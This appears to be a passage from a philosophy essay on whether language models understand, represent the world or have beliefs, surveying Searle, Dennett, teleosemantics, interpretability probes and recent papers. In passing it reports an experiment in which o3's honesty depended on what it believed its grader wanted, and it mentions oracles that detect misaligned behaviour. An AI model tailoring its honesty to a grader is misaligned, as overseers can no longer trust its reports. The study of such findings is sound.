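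He concludes that even if a language model were conscious, its sentences might mean nothing to it. It would also need what he calls epistemic commitment. Its states would have to be correct or incorrect for the model itself, and it would have to be accountable to the facts and able in principle to recognize its own mistakes. He thinks models lack this commitment because training only optimizes probabilities, and that human feedback may improve their answers without giving them intentionality.

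The example shows that someone can consciously produce signs without grasping their meaning. But the copier has thoughts about other things, such as the shape of a bird's head or whether her ink is running out, so the example gives us no reason to think that a conscious being could lack intentional states altogether. His claim about feedback is also more an assertion than an argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe how rewarding true answers could give a model's states a standard of correctness, and he doesn't explain where their account fails.

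His best reply would be that such a standard isn't a standard for the model, since a state can have a function even if its performance doesn't matter to the system. But a frog that keeps snapping at pellets shows no sign of recognizing its mistake, so if intentionality requires the ability to recognize mistakes, the frog's state isn't about flies, food or anything else. Edelman and Freeman could hardly accept a requirement that strict, since they wanted to explain how animals without language come to have states about their surroundings.

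## What each position says about present AI systems

When people say that a language model merely processes text, some mean that it doesn't know how the world works, and others mean that it has no experience of anything. These claims differ because a model could know physics perfectly and still have no experience.

### What "understand" can mean

Suppose someone asks a system where Mars will be next March. The system may understand the question only in the sense that it answers correctly. It may also have an internal model that explains the answer, for example by working out the planet's path from the forces on it. It may grasp what "Mars" refers to. And it may understand consciously, so that it experiences seeing why the answer is right.

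A system can have one kind of understanding without the others. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each reply in a database of all possible exchanges. It would give good answers without an internal model of anything it discussed. A child who can point to Mars knows what the word refers to but can't predict where the planet will be.

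Searle was concerned with reference and consciousness. He granted that the Chinese room gives the right answers, but he thought that no program could give its symbols meaning. Edelman and Freeman were also concerned with aboutness, but they traced it to value and action. A functionalist who calls a system a mere processor means that its states don't play the causal roles of beliefs. A defender of teleosemantics who says the same means that nothing in the system's history gave those states the function of tracking the world. Dennett would mean that treating the system as a believer doesn't help us predict it.

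Popular critics usually object that a language model has no internal model of what it discusses. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever 2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called such systems "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cappelen and Dever object to the step from "it completes text" to "it just completes text". A van Gogh painting consists of pigments in oil, but that isn't all it is. Millière and Buckner find a similar mistake in the claim that models trained to predict tokens only predict tokens, which treats the training objective as a complete description of what the system does.

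A critic can repair the argument by adding that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything" includes understanding and answering questions, the critic has accepted that the model does these things. If it excludes them, the critic has begged the question by assuming that the model doesn't. But a critic could have evidence for excluding them, if looking inside a model revealed only a store of memorized phrases. Researchers who have looked inside models have found something more complicated.

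### From a board game to planetary orbits

The best-known early test is a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* It used Othello-GPT, the small network that learned from written records of Othello moves. The researchers trained separate programs, called probes, to guess from the network's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. The researchers also excluded from the training data all games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, and the network did just as well on those games.

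Another small network learned a more general method than Othello-GPT's patchwork of local rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 7 is 4. It first memorized the sums in its training data and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it did well on new sums too. By then it had discarded the memorized answers and was placing numbers around a circle and adding them by rotation. This is a clear case of an internal model that explains why the answers are right.

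Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found that a network can make excellent predictions without such a model. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

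The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that applies to many other problems. It gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

The researchers gave the trained network 1% of the true forces in our solar system and trained it further to predict the rest. If it had been using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, this should have been easy, but its predictions were poor. They then trained it on forces from thousands of solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. The program found five different formulas. None was Newton's law, and three didn't include distance.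 When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

The researchers trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were nearly the same. This suggests that the first network's failure wasn't only due to its data, although those orbits may have contained too little information about mass, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun.

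They also devised a more general test. Suppose a counter starts at the left end of a line with five positions. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to position 2. The researchers trained networks to predict such moves, then labeled each position 0 or 1 at random, trained the network further on 100 labeled examples and asked it about other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that keeps track of the position should give those two sequences the same answer, whatever the labels are. The test produces two scores:

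respecting state = how often sequences that end in the same position get the same answer

distinguishing state = how often sequences that end in different positions get different answers

Random labels often match by chance, so the researchers rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They applied the same test to Othello, with boards in place of positions. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. The same network without training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore gave it no advantage in learning other facts about the board.

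The errors suggest that this is because the network kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. When the researchers trained it to reconstruct the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. This result is compatible with the earlier finding that probes can read Othello-GPT's board, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use when it learns something new. Training on 100 examples might also fail to reveal an internal model that the network has.

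The orbit network is therefore good evidence that prediction doesn't guarantee an explanatory model, but much weaker evidence that the network's states weren't about planets. Kepler didn't know Newton's law either, and he was clearly thinking about Mars. A better reason to doubt that the network's states were about planets is that its main training involved only simulated ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein report that Beckmann and Queloz (2026) have since distinguished having a concept from tracking the facts that connect concepts, and both from finding a compact principle behind those facts. By that standard, the clock-arithmetic network found a principle but the orbit network didn't. Karvonen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it in ordinary language. These "activation oracles" have detected misaligned behavior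 that later training had introduced. An oracle can show that a model's activity contains some information, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers still have to change the activity and see what happens.

### Where strong models still fall short

Current language models do far more than small networks trained on a single task. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, apparently without any published instructions to follow. The model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. The article also describes areas where the model still falls well behind people, though no longer because of simple errors or made-up facts.

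*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

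These are failures of competence. If an inexperienced analyst leaves the most important finding out of her report on a data center, the report is still about the data center. Searle would say that a model's report, however good, gets its meaning from the people who read it.

Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that a system has no mind. Young children make things up, ignore questions and refuse to defend what they say, but nobody concludes that they have no thoughts. Aliens with perfect recall would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds just because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

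Failures bear on what a system's states are about when they affect what it can tell apart, as semantic dementia does in people. If a model confused data centers with warehouses in every context, we could doubt how far its states were about data centers, but Epoch's models didn't fail in that way. Failures matter more on Dennett's view, because he holds that a system doesn't have beliefs and desires if it behaves so erratically that attributing them doesn't help us predict it.

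### Starting from what ChatGPT seems to do

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from the everyday observation that if we ask ChatGPT what the capital of France is, it understands the question and answers it. We recognize such acts in other people without examining their brains, and Cappelen and Dever think we should trust the same practice with ChatGPT. The next step, as Millière and Buckner explain, is holism about the mind. Answering a question requires beliefs about the subject and an intention to answer, so whatever justifies saying that ChatGPT answers also justifies attributing those states to it.

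The argument doesn't depend on functionalism, and Cappelen and Dever deny that research on a model's internal mechanisms can reveal its mental states. The experiments on Othello and orbits would therefore make little difference to them.

Cappelen and Dever answer eight objections that ChatGPT lacks something a mind needs. The supposedly missing features include a body, the capacity for pleasure, internal representations and intrinsic intentionality. Each objection depends on two claims, that ChatGPT lacks the feature and that a mind requires it, and a defender can deny either. For example, Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT does aim at truth and does have evidence for its beliefs. They answer the objection that its words have no link to the world by arguing that there is no symbol grounding problem.

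A defender can also turn such an objection around. Searle argues that understanding requires intrinsic intentionality, that a programmed computer has none, and that it therefore understands nothing. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT understands can accept his first premise and conclude that ChatGPT has intrinsic intentionality. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the observation that ChatGPT understands. Searle would describe the same event differently, saying that ChatGPT produced the word "Paris" after receiving a question. Blockhead would produce it too, and we would presumably withdraw the claim that Blockhead had understood once we learned about its database.

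Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) raise a related objection in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. People readily describe an animation of moving triangles and circles as a story of pursuit and fear, and they attributed understanding and empathy to ELIZA, an early chatbot that relied on fairly superficial cues. Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent model wouldn't show that the impression is correct, because a better program might just produce a stronger illusion.

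This objection seems right. We developed our ways of recognizing minds by dealing with people and animals, and their reliability there doesn't guarantee that they work on machines trained to write like people. But Freire and colleagues haven't shown that the impression is mistaken. To settle that, we would need evidence besides the conversation, such as facts about the model's internal states or training.

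### Representations without settled desires

Goldstein and Levinstein rely on this kind of evidence. In their 2026 article in *Philosophy of AI*, they check language models against each condition that leading theories set for mental representation. A model's internal states carry information about the world, and changing them changes what the model writes. These states support something like ordinary reasoning, and their structure can mirror what they represent. In one experiment, GPT-3 learned from a few examples to say whether a 1 in a grid of zeros lay to the north or east, and could then identify south and west too.

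The last condition is a history of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training on text prediction can meet it, because representing the world is often an efficient way to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasize later training that rewards factual accuracy. The difference matters where people often get a fact wrong, because training only on text prediction rewards a model for predicting their errors.

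Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an octopus that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined in 2020. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who send messages through it. Then one of these people invents a catapult. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't connect the messages to anything on land. Goldstein and Levinstein find the case unclear, but point out that a clever enough octopus might form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

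They conclude there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. On the interpretationist view they examine, a system can't have one without the other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so a system whose actions are incoherent has neither beliefs nor desires.

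People do much of their work in text, so producing only text doesn't rule out action. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. An early version of ChatGPT that had played the responder tended to make more generous offers when it later became the proposer. This suggests it was sensitive to the other player's position, although the earlier rounds in its context window might have shifted its answers in some simpler way. Coding agents are better evidence, since they write a plan, follow it across many files and revise it when a test fails.

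Goldstein and Levinstein have three doubts about agents. The first is that users set an agent's goals, but an employee who takes on her manager's project also wants it to succeed. The second is that agents begin each session with no memory of earlier ones, but this doesn't apply to agents that load saved notes. The third, which is harder to answer, is that training, developers' instructions and users' requests push an agent's behavior in different directions, and the result may be a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires.

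They regard instability as the most serious threat. A small change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which is hard to explain if it has one set of goals. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behavior. Experiments on o3 offer some support for this kind of reply, because late in training the model's honesty and coding style both depended on what it believed its grader wanted.

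Researchers also lack a good way to detect a model's beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who tested probes that seemed to detect from a model's activity whether it took a sentence to be true. When they tried the probes on negations of the same sentences, the probes did worse than chance, apparently because they had picked up some feature that usually goes with true sentences. The model might still have beliefs that the probes missed.

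### Prayer and rain

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, published in the same journal, allows that language models might have intentions but argues that they can't have any about other minds. His argument begins with a study of church records from Murcia in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had prayed for it in the previous month. Droughts explain the pattern, because they led people to pray and also tended to end in rain. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

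P(rain | prayer) > P(rain)

is true, but it doesn't follow that

P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain)

where "do" means that someone intervenes and prays whatever the weather has been. Pearl argues that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions, and ordinary language models don't. Tiehen infers that they can't understand causes. Since we understand beliefs and desires partly by what they cause, he concludes that language models have no concept of them.

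If Tiehen is right, ChatGPT can't assert that Paris is the capital of France. He draws on an account in which a speaker who asserts something intends her listener to come to believe it by recognizing that intention, so she needs the concept of a belief. His argument would undermine Cappelen and Dever's starting point, at least if answering a question means making an assertion. It leaves open whether a model's states could be about Paris.

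The weak step is the claim that models learn only from correlations. Their training text includes many reports of people intervening and seeing what happened, from medical trials to repair manuals. An agent also intervenes for itself when it changes a line of code and runs the program again, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of changes that worked more likely. Tiehen acknowledges that models do fairly well on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but argues that they must use a different mechanism from ours. They may well do so, but that would show they lack a concept of belief only if no other mechanism could supply one.

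### The verdicts side by side

The table shows whether each position allows a system's states to be about things in their own right. The bare language model has completed its later training but takes in and produces only text. The robot, like the block-sorting NOMAD, learns from a value system as it acts. Edelman, Freeman, Searle and Dennett didn't assess the latest systems, so their rows apply their stated views to these systems.

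| Position | Bare language model | Agent with memory and tools | Learning robot with a value system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edelman and Freeman | No. It doesn't act on its surroundings, and no value signal changes it during use. | Probably not. It acts and keeps records, but its notes aren't a memory that value has shaped. | No clear answer. Edelman would also want the right kind of simulated brain, and Freeman would want the robot to form its own goals. |
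| Searle | No. It runs a program, and its words get their meaning from people. | No. Notes and search results only give the program more symbols. | No, if a program controls it. A machine with the brain's causal powers could qualify, but he doesn't say what those powers are. |
| Functionalism | No clear answer. It depends on whether the model's states play the roles of beliefs, and whether links to the world through text are enough. | A stronger case. Its records and plans guide what it does, and the results change them. | Yes, if its states have the right roles and causes. The value system matters only for what it contributes to these. |
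| Dennett | To some extent. Treating it as a believer often predicts its answers, but small changes in wording can upset the prediction. | Yes, when its goals and beliefs reliably predict what it does over a long task. | Yes, but a simple robot has only a few simple beliefs and desires. |
| Teleosemantics | No clear answer. Rewarding true answers may give its states the function of tracking the world, but some think they track only what people say. | Yes, for states that training kept because they helped its actions succeed. Adding tools afterwards isn't enough. | Yes, for states that gained control because of what they indicate. What exactly they mean may remain unsettled. |

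Suppose a developer connects a trained language model to a web browser and a folder of notes without further training. A functionalist can say that the system has gained new beliefs, because its notes will guide what it does next week. According to teleosemantics, the model's internal states keep the same functions, because their history hasn't changed. The two theories agree about many systems but disagree about this one, even though they describe the same behavior.

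Some current systems don't fit neatly into any column. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and outperformed most AI systems built to control robots. But its weights normally stay the same whether a movement succeeds or fails. Edelman and Freeman would therefore have to rank it below NOMAD, which could do little more than follow a light and collect blocks. They could accept this ranking, since neither measured aboutness by skill.
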